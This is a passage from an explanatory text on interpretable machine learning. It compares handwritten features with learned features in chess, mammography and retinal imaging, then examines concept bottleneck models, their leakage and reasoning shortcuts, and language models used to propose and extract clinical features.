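Chess is a much cleaner test, with nearly raw input. Stockfish, a free program and one of the strongest in the world, searches many moves ahead and scores each resulting position. Until 2020, it computed this score from features its developers had written by hand, such as passed pawns, king safety and rooks on open files. The reasoning layer was roughly a weighted sum, with one set of weights for the middlegame and another for the endgame. The developers tested changes in huge numbers of games played on volunteers' computers, and kept a change only if it did well.

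In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network that could take over this job. Its inputs are about 41,000 yes/no facts for each side, such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on f6". They describe little more than where the pieces stand, and nobody programmed the definition of a passed pawn into the network. Since a move usually changes only a few inputs, the program can update the network's first layer without recomputing all of it.

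The developers then matched the two versions against each other:

| Test | Games | Network won | Network lost | Drawn | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast games, one processor thread | 60,000 | 24,193 | 8,543 | 27,264 | 92.8 |
| Slower games, eight threads | 40,000 | 12,756 | 2,677 | 24,567 | 89.5 |

To get the Elo gain, count a draw as half a win. In the fast games, the network scored (24,193 + 27,264/2) / 60,000 = 63.0%, and the gain is

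400 · log₁₀(0.630 / 0.370) ≈ 92.8

The old evaluation is unlikely to have done worse for lack of tuning, because the developers had been refining it for more than a decade and the network was new. Both versions also used the same search. The network was at a disadvantage in speed, since it took longer per position and the program could examine only about 80% as many. But the test changed the features and the reasoning layer together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Separating the two effects would require training a comparable network on the handwritten features.

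The network also relied on human knowledge. The developers trained it to predict the scores that Stockfish gave to millions of positions after a search, and those scores came from the handwritten evaluation. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, still used that evaluation directly for positions in which one side was far ahead in material, where a quick estimate was good enough. The developers removed it completely in version 16.1, in February 2024.

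Sutton's essay, published the year before the change, describes almost exactly this sequence. The sequence also limits what we can conclude from Shapiro's endgame trees. His experts found features that were nearly perfect for answering a yes/no question about positions with four pieces. For whole games, many skilled people worked for years with far better testing tools, and their features still fell well short.

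In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess only by playing against itself, for expert-defined features from an older version of Stockfish. They could predict many of these features from the network's internal values with a simple weighted sum. Experts had apparently named much of what the network computes, even if their own evaluation used it less effectively.

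### Breast cancer risk from questionnaires and mammograms

In medicine, the comparison is usually between a model that uses a few recorded facts and one that uses an image. The Tyrer-Cuzick model estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from facts such as her age, her relatives' illnesses, her age when her first child was born, and earlier biopsies. In 2019, Adam Yala and colleagues compared it with models they had trained on records and mammograms from a large hospital in Massachusetts. They tested how well each model predicted cancer within five years in 3,937 women.

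| Model | Input | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Tyrer-Cuzick | risk factors | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression trained at the hospital | risk factors | 0.67 |
| Neural network | mammogram | 0.68 |
| Neural network | mammogram and risk factors | 0.70 |

The second row shows that 5 of the 8 points gained between the first and last rows came from fitting a simple formula to the hospital's own patients, without any image. Only the remaining 3 points reflect what the network found in the mammogram that the recorded risk factors had missed. The estimates have a margin of error of about 0.05 either way, so the exact split could easily be different.

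In 2021, Yala and colleagues published a stronger network, Mirai, which combines the four standard X-ray views of a mammogram and estimates cancer risk for each of the next five years. Of the women at the Massachusetts hospital who developed cancer within five years, Mirai had placed 42% in its high-risk group, compared with 23% for Tyrer-Cuzick.

Later tests confirmed the advantage but suggested it was smaller. In 2022, Mirai's developers tested it at seven hospitals in five countries and found values between 0.75 and 0.84 on a version of the AUC that also accounts for when each cancer appeared. In 2023, Vignesh Arasu and colleagues evaluated it separately on patients of a Californian health system. Mirai's AUC for cancer within five years was 0.67, compared with 0.61 for another risk model based on recorded facts. Adding those facts to the networks' scores improved them only slightly. Some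 of the cancers such a network predicts for the first year are already visible in the image, and a questionnaire cannot detect them.

In 2024, Jon Donnelly, Rudin and others asked how much of Mirai's complexity was necessary. Their simplified model, AsymMirai, keeps Mirai's early layers, which turn each region of an image into a list of numbers, but replaces all the later layers with a single comparison. It lines up the left and right breasts, finds where they differ most, and uses the size of that difference as the risk score. Radiologists also look for such asymmetries.

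On mammograms from 81,824 patients in Georgia, AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 for predicting cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. For cancer within five years, the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.71. Both differences were statistically significant and about as large as the gap between the first two rows of the 2019 table, though AsymMirai's developers called the performance similar. They also reported a three-year AUC of 0.92 for women in whom the model kept highlighting the same tissue, but there were only 183 women in that group.

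Because the two models share their early layers, comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the reasoning layer for images. The model with the simpler layer scores about 5 points lower. AsymMirai is only partly readable. A doctor can see where the breasts differ and check that place, but can't see what kind of difference the program has found, because the numbers it compares don't correspond to named features. Making it more readable would require training the network to produce features that radiologists know, as concept bottleneck models do.

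### Sex from photographs of the retina

Experts can write down only the features they know about. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. The network was trained to predict risk factors for heart disease, including the patient's sex, which it predicted with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists had examined such photographs for generations but knew of no feature that would let them tell a patient's sex.

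The gap in this case came almost entirely from missing features, so neither another reasoning layer nor more tuning would have closed it. The finding had no direct medical use because a patient's sex is normally in the records. But experts could be missing signs of a disease in the same way.

Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues later tried to identify what the network had detected. They measured describable features, such as the shape of the optic disc and the course of the blood vessels, in 112 healthy volunteers. In 2020, a regression on these features reached an AUC of about 0.78, which is far better than guessing but well below the network's result, although the small sample makes a direct comparison unfair.

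Parsa Delavari and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise sex from images of eyes. They studied maps of the parts of each image that affected its output and listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. They confirmed nine of these in a second set of images and five of the nine in a third. For example, male eyes had longer, more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc. The researchers then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance before the training and improved significantly afterwards.

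So experts may be able to learn features that none of them knows today. The maps in this project were post-hoc explanations of the kind that Rudin distrusts, but the researchers used them only to form hypotheses, which they then tested on new eyes. End-to-end learning can supply expert-defined features if somebody names and checks them, though nobody has shown that the named features capture everything the network uses.

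In 2021, Edward Korot and colleagues trained another such network, which identified sex correctly in 86.5% of test photographs from the same collection. On 252 photographs from a London eye hospital, its accuracy fell to 78.6%. It was right for 85.4% of the healthy eyes there but only 69.4% of those with disease at the fovea, the part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision.

### What benchmarks leave out

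Most benchmarks draw their training and test cases at random from the same collection, so they miss this kind of failure. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* includes a test on artificially changed data. For yes/no questions, it changes the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two. For numerical tasks, it withholds a quarter of the range during training and tests the models on that quarter. EBMs kept their general advantage, while linear regression and ordinary decision trees did relatively worse in the numerical tasks. This test does not imitate the differences in equipment, patients and ways of recording data that may arise when a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere.

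BeyondArena, a newer benchmark that Cheng and colleagues describe, is more realistic. Some of its 142 datasets keep whole groups of related cases together or use earlier cases to predict later ones. But the 41 methods in its classification ranking include no additive models or short rule lists, and the only readable ones are linear, so the benchmark can't show whether an EBM's small deficit would grow or disappear under these conditions.

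A high score can also result from a fault in the data. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which identifies the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's anatomy. Such a network would score well on a benchmark with images from the same hospitals. Her claim that nobody could have missed the problem with an interpretable model, or even an explainable one, is too strong. The apartment buyers in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see the formula and still followed it when it gave an absurd price.

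The title of the cardiovascular study attributes the high accuracy reported in some earlier work to another fault, target leakage, in which a column reveals part of the answer. For example, the column may record a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis. Every kind of model will use such a column, so comparing models won't expose the problem. In a points table or an additive model, the builder may see that one row has a suspiciously large effect and ask where it came from.

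Even a correct score may be a poor measure of how useful a model is in practice. Rudin and colleagues cite a model for selecting embryos in fertility treatment whose developers included many embryos in the test that anyone could rule out. Such cases raise the AUC, although the model is no better at the difficult choices a clinic would want it for.

A hospital or court can't work out the gap for its own problem from an average over dozens of datasets. The gap was under 0.005 for the cardiovascular survey and 0.05 for AsymMirai. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. They would then have to build at least one interpretable model, and the people affected could judge whether the extra accuracy justified using a black box.

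## Experiments on networks trained to detect expert-named features

A concept bottleneck model first predicts features that experts have named, then uses only those predictions to produce its output, whereas AsymMirai compares unnamed numbers. The model keeps the form y = g(φ(x)), but φ is now a neural network that learns to detect features such as "crackles" from the raw recording, so nobody has to mark each feature by hand or write a program to detect it.

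*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. Others had built similar models for faces and animals in 2009, but end-to-end networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed how to convert almost any end-to-end network by giving one of its layers one output per named feature and adding a training penalty for outputs that differ from people's labels.

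### Three ways to train the two parts

Every training case i needs a raw input xᵢ, a correct answer yᵢ and a human label zᵢⱼ for each feature j. Let ℓ be the loss for a single prediction. In independent training, the two parts never meet until the model is in use:

φ minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(φⱼ(xᵢ), zᵢⱼ)

g minimises Σᵢ ℓ(g(zᵢ), yᵢ)

Sequential training fits φ in the same way but then trains g on the network's predictions instead of the human labels:

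g minimises Σᵢ ℓ(g(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

If the network tends to report 0.6 for faint crackles that a doctor would record as 1, g can learn to treat 0.6 as a strong sign. Joint training fits both parts at once:

φ and g minimise Σᵢ [ ℓ(g(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + w · Σⱼ ℓ(φⱼ(xᵢ), zᵢⱼ) ]

The weight w sets how much the feature labels count. At w = 0, training is end-to-end, and as w grows, it approaches sequential training. At values in between, φ may depart somewhat from what doctors mean by "crackles" if that improves the answer.

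All three schemes let a person correct a feature and see the answer change. Suppose the clinic's points table receives fever = 1, low oxygen = 0 and crackles = 0.9 from a network. The total is 2.8 points, a risk of 23.1%, so the patient gets an X-ray. The doctor plays the recording, hears only the stethoscope rubbing on a shirt, and sets crackles to 0. The risk drops to 4.7%, and the patient goes home.

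### Knee X-rays and bird photographs

Koh and colleagues tested the schemes on two datasets that already had labelled features. The first contains 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The task was to predict a grade of arthritis from 0 to 3, using ten features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. At least two radiologists had graded each X-ray, but most of the feature labels came from a single reader.

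The second dataset contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers had answered 312 questions about each photograph, such as whether the wing was red. Because these labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. For example, if most crow photographs were labeled as showing black wings, they labeled every crow that way. They then kept the 112 features that at least ten species had after the vote.

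| Model | Knee grade, typical error | Birds, wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| End-to-end, with features as extra outputs | 0.425 | 16.2% |

For knees, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the end-to-end network. But knees are an unusually favourable case, because radiologists use these same features to assign the grade. For birds, even the best bottleneck model made more errors than the end-to-end network. The last model in the table was also trained to predict the features but did not base its answer on them, so correcting a feature would not change the answer.

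Koh and colleagues simulated the corrections by replacing predicted features with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten knee features reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was the most accurate once all ten features were correct, since its reasoning layer had learned from true values. The corrections made a joint model with w = 0.01 slightly less accurate, because its outputs had drifted too far from the features they were named after.

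The reasoning layers were less readable than the features. The knee model used a small neural network for its reasoning layer. Koh and colleagues found that correcting the features helped less when they replaced this network with a weighted sum, but they could not explain why. The bird model used weighted sums, but it had 22,400 weights, one for each pairing of its 112 features with 200 species.

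Named features also partly protected against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto one type of scene for training and a different one for testing. The end-to-end network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models. Several species share a feature such as a red wing, so that feature appeared against several backgrounds in training.

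They also derived when a bottleneck should save data, for the simple case in which every relationship is linear. With many training cases, the ratio of the independent model's avoidable error to the end-to-end model's is at most

((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of features, d the number of raw measurements, and σ_Y² and σ_C² the noise in the answers and in the feature labels. With 10 features, 1,000 measurements and feature labels a tenth as noisy as the answers, the ratio is 0.1. If the feature labels are as noisy as the answers, it is about 0.5. The calculation assumes that the features are sufficient.

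### How 0.51 can give away the answer

Leakage is information about the answer that a predicted feature contains beyond what its name describes. A yes/no feature has only two values, but a network outputs a number between them, and the reasoning layer can use differences in that number that no reader would notice.

Take a group of patients whose recordings are so noisy that nobody can tell whether they contain crackles. Half of the patients have crackles and half have pneumonia, and in this invented group the two are unrelated. The honest prediction for crackles is 0.5 every time. But the network can also hear how fast each patient breathes, which in this group reveals pneumonia perfectly, and the doctors defined no feature for breathing rate. Joint training can then set "crackles" to 0.51 for patients with pneumonia and 0.49 for the others, while the reasoning layer learns

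log-odds = 1,000 · (crackles − 0.5)

The log-odds are +10 or −10, so the risk is 99.995% or 0.005%. The average loss on the crackles labels rises from 0.6931 to 0.6933, while the loss on the diagnosis falls from 0.6931 to almost zero. Even with w = 1,000, the penalty would be 0.2, so the leak would still reduce the total loss.

A doctor who sees "crackles: 0.51" will think that the detection of crackles is uncertain and that the model's confident prediction is based on something else. If she makes a better recording, hears crackles and enters 1, the log-odds of pneumonia jump to +500, which is near certainty, even though crackles are unrelated to pneumonia in this group.

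*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. In task leakage, the predicted feature carries more information about the answer than the true feature does, I(ẑⱼ; y) > I(zⱼ; y). In the example, true crackles carry 0 bits about pneumonia and predicted crackles carry 1. In inter-concept leakage, a predicted feature carries more information about other features than the true values share.

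Leakage can occur without joint training. In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues had a model sort handwritten digits into odd and even using two features, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. The digits to be sorted included no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both features was always "no" and couldn't help separate odd from even. The model still did much better than chance using the predicted values. A 9 may look slightly more like a 4 than a 3 does, which shows up as small differences in the predicted values.

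### What bird models had learned

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) was an early test on the same knee and bird data. It included maps of the image regions used to detect individual features. For some features, such as wing pattern or leg colour, the maps covered the whole bird.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined how much the bird models depend on such cues. CUB, the bird dataset, is still the standard visual test for these models. The researchers first trained several kinds of classifier on the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph, but not on the photographs themselves. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, whereas reported accuracies for widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%.

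Part of the explanation is the majority vote, which gives all photographs of a species the same labels. Each species has its own combination of labels, so a network that recognises the species can fill in every feature correctly, including the colour of legs hidden in the grass, without detecting any of them. The species labels match the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Koh and colleagues' models matched the species labels about 97% of the time, which a network that reported only visible features could not have done.

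Saralajew and colleagues then restricted a network to computing each feature from a small patch of the photograph. The accuracy of a separate classifier that identified the species from the feature scores alone fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the human labels support. So most of the extra information had come from elsewhere in the image. Training the network on features and species together raised the species accuracy again but made the features less accurate.

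Using small image patches did not guarantee that the network based each feature on the right part of the bird. When trained on species labels, it used the head to predict features of the body, wings and tail. In another type of model, covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed the feature's score. Someone who corrected "wing colour" in such a model would be changing a number that the reasoning layer had learned to use as evidence of a species.

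The 37.5% is only an approximate limit, because a single crowdworker labelled each photograph, often imperfectly, and a network can legitimately use a shade of red that a yes/no label leaves out. Some of the gap between 37.5% and 70% may therefore reflect real evidence about the named features, though the restricted network's result suggests that much of it does not.

### Measuring and reducing leakage

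One measure compares accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true features, 0)

For a bird model with 70% accuracy, Λ would be 32.5 points if 37.5% were the best possible accuracy. In practice, nobody knows this limit, and poor feature labels make the leak look larger. A model can also leak without exceeding the limit if leaked information makes up for features that the network detects badly.

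Other measures of leakage use mutual information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports how much more information a predicted feature carries about the answer than its true value does, and how much more two predicted features carry about each other than their true values do. A standard bottleneck model scored 0.052 on the first measure and 0.012 on the second. A concept embedding model, which represents each feature by a list of numbers, scored 0.098 and 0.024. An energy-based model scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its features. Low leakage therefore doesn't show that a model uses its features. These figures come from one training run per model, on features that no expert had chosen.

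The surest remedy is independent training. In the pneumonia example, φ would be trained without diagnoses, and g would learn from human labels that crackles are irrelevant in this group. On the bird data, the independent model was less accurate than the joint one, with an error rate of 24.0% compared with 19.9%.

Another remedy is to round each prediction to yes or no before passing it to g, as in the hard bottleneck models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Rounding stops a leak through the difference between 0.97 and 0.98, but it turns 0.51 into "yes" and 0.49 into "no", so the leak in the example remains. It doesn't help with the bird labels either, because a list of 112 rounded features can still identify the species. Restricting the network to small patches works better there, but it loses most of the accuracy above 43%.

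Whether the accuracy gained through leakage is worth keeping depends on the model's purpose. Saralajew and colleagues cite Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that some leakage may be necessary when the named features are insufficient, as long as it is confined to a known part of the model. They agree that such a gain is not always a defect, but a doctor who relies on the feature names needs to know where the extra information entered.

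### Reasoning layers made of rules

So far, the reasoning layer has been a weighted sum or a small network. A neural-symbolic model uses logical rules instead, applied to features that a network has predicted. Barbiero (2025), in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, a lecture, explains a recent design with a learned rulebook. The network reports a probability for each feature and picks a rule, which marks every feature as required, forbidden or irrelevant. Suppose three features have probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, and the rule forbids the first, requires the second and ignores the third. The answer is then

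(1 − 0.2) × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72

A person can read the whole rulebook before use and check whether a safety requirement holds under every rule. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead arranges the features in a causal graph, so correcting a cause also updates its predicted effects.

Barbiero warns that proving a rule safe proves little if the features don't match their names. The problem is greatest when experts write the rules but nobody labels the features. DeepProbLog, a system that Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, can be trained this way. It is given the rule for addition and pairs of handwritten digit images labeled only with their sum, and it must learn which digit each image shows.

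### Reasoning shortcuts

A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of meanings to learned features that still yields correct answers through the reasoning layer. Suppose that the digits run from 0 to 4 and the training sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first sum forces the network to read 0 correctly, and the second then fixes 1. Let a, b and c be the numbers it reads for images of 2, 3 and 4. The other two sums require only that

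a + b = 5 and a + c = 6

With two equations and three unknowns, three readings fit:

| | Image of 2 | Image of 3 | Image of 4 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| First shortcut | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Second shortcut | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets every training sum right. It also gets new images right if they show only the same four sums, so an ordinary accuracy test cannot expose the misreading. The mistake appears when the network is given 3 + 4 and answers 5. The reasoning layer adds correctly in every case, but it receives misread digits, much as the chess tree received a reversed feature.

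More tasks help if they constrain the features differently. Adding the example 3 + 4 = 7 gives the equation b + c = 7, which leaves only the correct reading. Adding 1 + 1 = 2 changes nothing, since the readings of 0 and 1 were already determined. A second operation on the same pairs can also rule out the shortcuts. If the network must get the products right too, 2 × 3 = 6 rules out the second shortcut, which gives 4 × 1 = 4, and 2 × 4 = 8 rules out the first, which gives 3 × 3 = 9.

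Labels for a single digit would also be enough. Once the network reads 2 correctly, a = 2, so b = 3 and c = 4. Labels for images of 0 or 1 would not help. All of this assumes that the network reads each image separately and treats every 2 alike. If it processes both images together, it can output any two digits with the right total, and even a complete set of sums would not remove the ambiguity.

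For a real task, nobody can list the possible readings in advance. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues, who used these four sums in a 2024 paper, proposed training several networks that give the same answers but read the features as differently as possible. If the networks read images of 2 differently, an expert should label some of those first. Their earlier work gave an example from driving. Under the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will always stop correctly. If an engineer reuses its features in an ambulance that may pass red lights, the ambulance will also drive on when there is a pedestrian.

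### Letting unnamed information through

If experts have not named enough features, even a perfect φ leaves clashes. A side channel is a second path that carries information from the raw input to the answer without passing through the named features:

y = g(φ(x), r(x))

Here r(x) stands for any information the network learns that helps its predictions. Including it can restore the accuracy of end-to-end learning. One example is the residual model that Barbiero and colleagues proposed.

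Suppose the clinic adds such a term to its points table. A patient's 3 points alone give a risk of 26.9%, and the side channel adds 2 to the log-odds, which raises the risk to 73.1%. The doctor can see how fever and crackles contributed, but the term that raised the risk from moderate to high doesn't correspond to a named feature.

Corrections become unreliable too. If the doctor removes falsely detected crackles, the points table subtracts 2, but the side channel may have picked up the same false crackles and still count them. Koh and colleagues raised this objection in 2020 and suggested penalising the side channel for using information the named features already cover. A builder can at least switch the side channel off and measure how much accuracy the model loses. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, the loss can be large.

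Some side channels are harder to recognise. A concept embedding model computes two lists of numbers for each feature, e⁺(x) for "present" and e⁻(x) for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

e = p · e⁺(x) + (1 − p) · e⁻(x)

The screen shows only p. If a doctor sets p to 1, the model uses e⁺(x), which still depends on the whole recording. Saralajew and colleagues could not reconstruct such a model's predictions on the bird data from the feature scores it displayed.

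Letting a network choose between rules can have the same effect. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) give the reasoning layer several formulas and let a network choose among them for each case. Users can specify the mathematical operations they understand, and a search program builds formulas from those. De Santis and colleagues report that using several formulas can compensate for missing features, and they consider the model interpretable because a person can inspect every formula.

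But the network that picks the formula sees the raw input, so its choice can carry information that the named features lack. In the earlier example of 100 patients with identical features, the minimum was 30 errors. If the model has two formulas, "always predict a bad outcome" and "always predict a good one", a network that selects the right one for each patient makes no errors. Both formulas are readable, but neither explains the predictions. With M formulas, the choice can carry up to log₂ M bits of unnamed information, so a short list of formulas limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

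A model with a side channel can therefore claim interpretability only for the part of the answer that the named features determine.

### Classifying stars with twelve named features

*Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3* (Yin, 2026) compares bottleneck models with ordinary classifiers. The data come from Gaia, a European space telescope that recorded how the brightness of millions of stars changes over time. Yin selected 18,000 stars of six types and described them by 12 features, such as the star's colour, the period of its brightness cycle and the shape of its light curve (a graph of brightness over time). Every model in the table received these features directly from the Gaia catalogue.

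| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 99.8% |
| Random forest | 99.8% |
| Bottleneck with four numbers per feature | 99.1% |
| Plain neural network | 95.8% |
| Main bottleneck model | 94.4% |
| Logistic regression | 91.7% |

Most of the 5.4-point gap between the first and fifth rows reflects the difference between neural networks and trees. The main bottleneck model is a small neural network that uses the 12 named features, and the plain network, which is wider, scores only 1.4 points higher. Yin attributes the whole gap to the bottleneck, as performance lost in exchange for a guarantee that the model uses only named features. But the random forest also received only those 12 features, so it has the same guarantee.

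The model in the third row computes each group of four numbers from a single feature, so it has no additional information, yet it performs nearly as well as the trees. The features were therefore close to sufficient, and the main model's reasoning layer did not make full use of them. An additive model, which also transforms each feature separately, might have come closer to the trees while staying readable, but Yin did not include one.

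Missing data may have helped the trees. For three of the six types, the catalogue had no values for the features describing the curve's shape, so Yin filled the gaps with constants. One feature was exactly 5.0 for every star of those types, and a tree can isolate such a value with two splits. When Yin replaced these constants with random values, the main bottleneck model lost 1.1 points.

Another version had to predict the 12 features from light curves of 2,500 stars. It classified 92.9% of the stars correctly. It predicted colour, average brightness and period most accurately, but it received all three as inputs and only had to pass them on. It was much less accurate on several features it had to work out from the curve.

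Yin then added noise to the predicted features, which reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 52.7%. Replacing them all with the true values raised it only to 68.5%. Yin calls this a recovery of 73.7% of the lost accuracy, but that figure is 68.5 divided by 92.9. The correction recovered 15.8 of the 40.2 points lost, or 39%. The model was far more accurate with its own predictions than with the true values, so an astronomer who corrected every feature would usually make it less accurate. Its reasoning layer had learned to use the network's predicted values for each named feature, which differed from the physical quantities.

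The models also performed poorly on stars from OGLE, a survey by a telescope in Chile. Without retraining, the main bottleneck model classified 17.5% of them correctly, about the same as guessing, and the random forest 43.8%. After retraining on some of the new stars, the bottleneck model reached 53.3% and the random forest 96.3%. Yin points out that the named features at least show which measurements differ between the surveys, which is useful, but the random forest has the same 12 inputs and allows the same comparison.

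### The labels these tests depend on

All these experiments used data in which the features were already labeled. Even in the knee study, which used years of work by radiologists, the labels were incomplete. Most features had been recorded only for patients who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and the researchers assumed that these features were absent in everyone else. As a result, they could not distinguish the two mildest grades and merged them.

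Most hospitals have images and diagnoses but no such list of features for each image. Experts would have to label the features, although the knee results suggest that a builder who has these labels may need fewer images. Using the model also takes expert time, and *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) identifies the work of checking and correcting a large set of predicted features as an obstacle to practical use. Researchers have tried to reduce the labelling by having language models name the features.

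The benefit to people is less certain than the accuracy figures. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who knew the recorded value of every feature, an assumption they acknowledge is optimistic for birds. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, a review of work from 2021 and 2022, Michel--Delétie and Sarker observe that researchers generally assess the interpretability of their own systems.

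Without feature labels, a builder also can't check whether the network has learned the right meanings. The bird dataset also records where the beak, wings and other visible parts are in each photograph, which allowed Saralajew and colleagues to show that the models relied on the wrong areas of the photographs. A clinic that trained a network to report "crackles" would need doctors to listen to a sample of the recordings before it could rule out leakage or a shortcut.

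## Experiments with language models in the expert's place

Few hospitals can spare doctors to name features and label thousands of recordings, so researchers have tried giving parts of this work to language models. These are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary language, often about images too. A language model can suggest which features to use, read a feature's value from a note or photograph, or write the rules that combine the features. All three uses could ease the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, but they differ in how they affect the readability of the finished model.

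### Proposing features

A builder can ask a language model once for a long list of features and keep the useful ones. The list then has to contain every important feature from the start, and somebody has to obtain values for hundreds of candidates. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, replaced the list with a loop called BC-LLM. The builder fixes the number of features, often at about five. The language model extracts short phrases from every case and suggests a starting set. The program then repeats these steps for each feature in turn:

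1. It splits the training cases at random into two parts and drops one feature.
2. On the first part, a regression finds the phrases that best predict the outcome alongside the remaining features.
3. The language model sees those phrases and proposes replacements. From "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury", it might propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
4. The language model answers the proposed questions for every case.
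5. The program uses the second part to decide between a proposed feature and the dropped one.

With a single candidate, the chance of accepting it is

α = min(1, P(outcomes in part two | new features) / P(outcomes in part two | old features))

where both probabilities come from models fitted to part one. If the new feature makes the held-out outcomes more probable, the program always accepts it. If it makes them half as probable, the program accepts it half the time. The program keeps the successive feature sets and averages their predictions, and the share of sets that contain a feature indicates how strongly the data support it.

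The split is a compromise, because a language model that saw no data would propose many irrelevant features, and one that saw all the data would leave none for testing its proposals. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, the loop settles on the features that predict best, even if the language model's suggestions are poor or inconsistent. But the proof takes the language model's answers as the feature values, so it doesn't show that those values match the features' names.

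They tested the loop on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used, divided into 37 tasks, each of which was to tell apart species within one family. They hid the species names and told the language model only to find features that predicted a label. BC-LLM identified 68.0% of the birds correctly, compared with 65.8% for a model using features defined and annotated by people. Asking for features only once, based on the phrases, gave 64.0%, and a list of 370 features that a language model had suggested without the phrases gave 55.5%. The first three results have margins of error of almost 7 points, so BC-LLM may not be better than the model using human features. Those features also came from crowdworkers, not ornithologists. Even with the names hidden, a language model could still recognise a species and answer questions about its wings from memory.

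In a more realistic test, BC-LLM added four features from doctors' notes to a hospital data science team's model, which used laboratory results and other tabular data to predict whether heart failure patients would return to hospital. Training used 1,000 patients. On 500 others, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.64, with a margin of 0.06 either way. Four clinicians rated how predictive the features seemed on a scale from 1 to 3. BC-LLM's features averaged 2.5, while those of the original model and two other methods averaged at most 2.1. The clinicians noted that "substance dependence" often appears in notes but rarely in tabular data, and that a feature about scheduled follow-up appointments suggested something the hospital could change. Another feature, "complex medical history", appeared in 59% of the feature sets, but two doctors could easily disagree about which patients have one.

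### Measuring features

*Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction* (Wang, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) compared language models directly with clinicians on the task of predicting whether prostate cancer would return within five years of treatment. Oncologists and data scientists at Stanford spent about a year defining features and extracting them from patients' notes by hand. One feature was the percentage of each biopsy sample that contained cancer. Some reports gave only the length of the cancer in millimetres or centimetres, so the reader had to find the sample's total length elsewhere in the text and divide.

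The researchers then built SNOW, a chain of language models with separate instructions. One reads a collection of notes and proposes features, and another extracts their values from each note. A checking model compares a sample of values with the notes, then keeps the feature, drops it, cleans up its values or has them extracted again with better instructions. When a feature summarises others, such as the highest value across all biopsy samples, another model writes Python code to calculate it. A logistic regression makes the final prediction.

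| Features added to basic patient data | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.691 |
| Clinicians chose the features and read the values | 0.771 |
| Clinicians chose the features, a language model read the values | 0.732 |
| SNOW did both | 0.761 |

The second and third rows use the same list of features, so the difference of 0.039 is an estimate of what was lost when the language model did the reading. SNOW then recovered most of that loss with features of its own. Wang and colleagues conclude that SNOW matched the clinicians, but only 11 of their 147 patients had a recurrence. Moving one of those 11 from the lowest predicted risk to the highest would change the AUC by about 0.09, which is more than the difference between the first two rows.

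These results also don't measure how often the language model and the clinicians recorded the same value. Jingwei Huang and colleagues measured such agreement in 2024, using GPT-3.5 to read pathology reports. The model's classifications of lung cancers matched the experts' records 89% of the time, and many of the errors came from misapplying the rules for cancer stages. For two simpler features of bone tumours in children, agreement was above 98%. An accuracy of 89% can be too low for a model with many features. If a model used ten features, each correct 89% of the time, and the errors were independent, only 31% of patients would have ten correct values.

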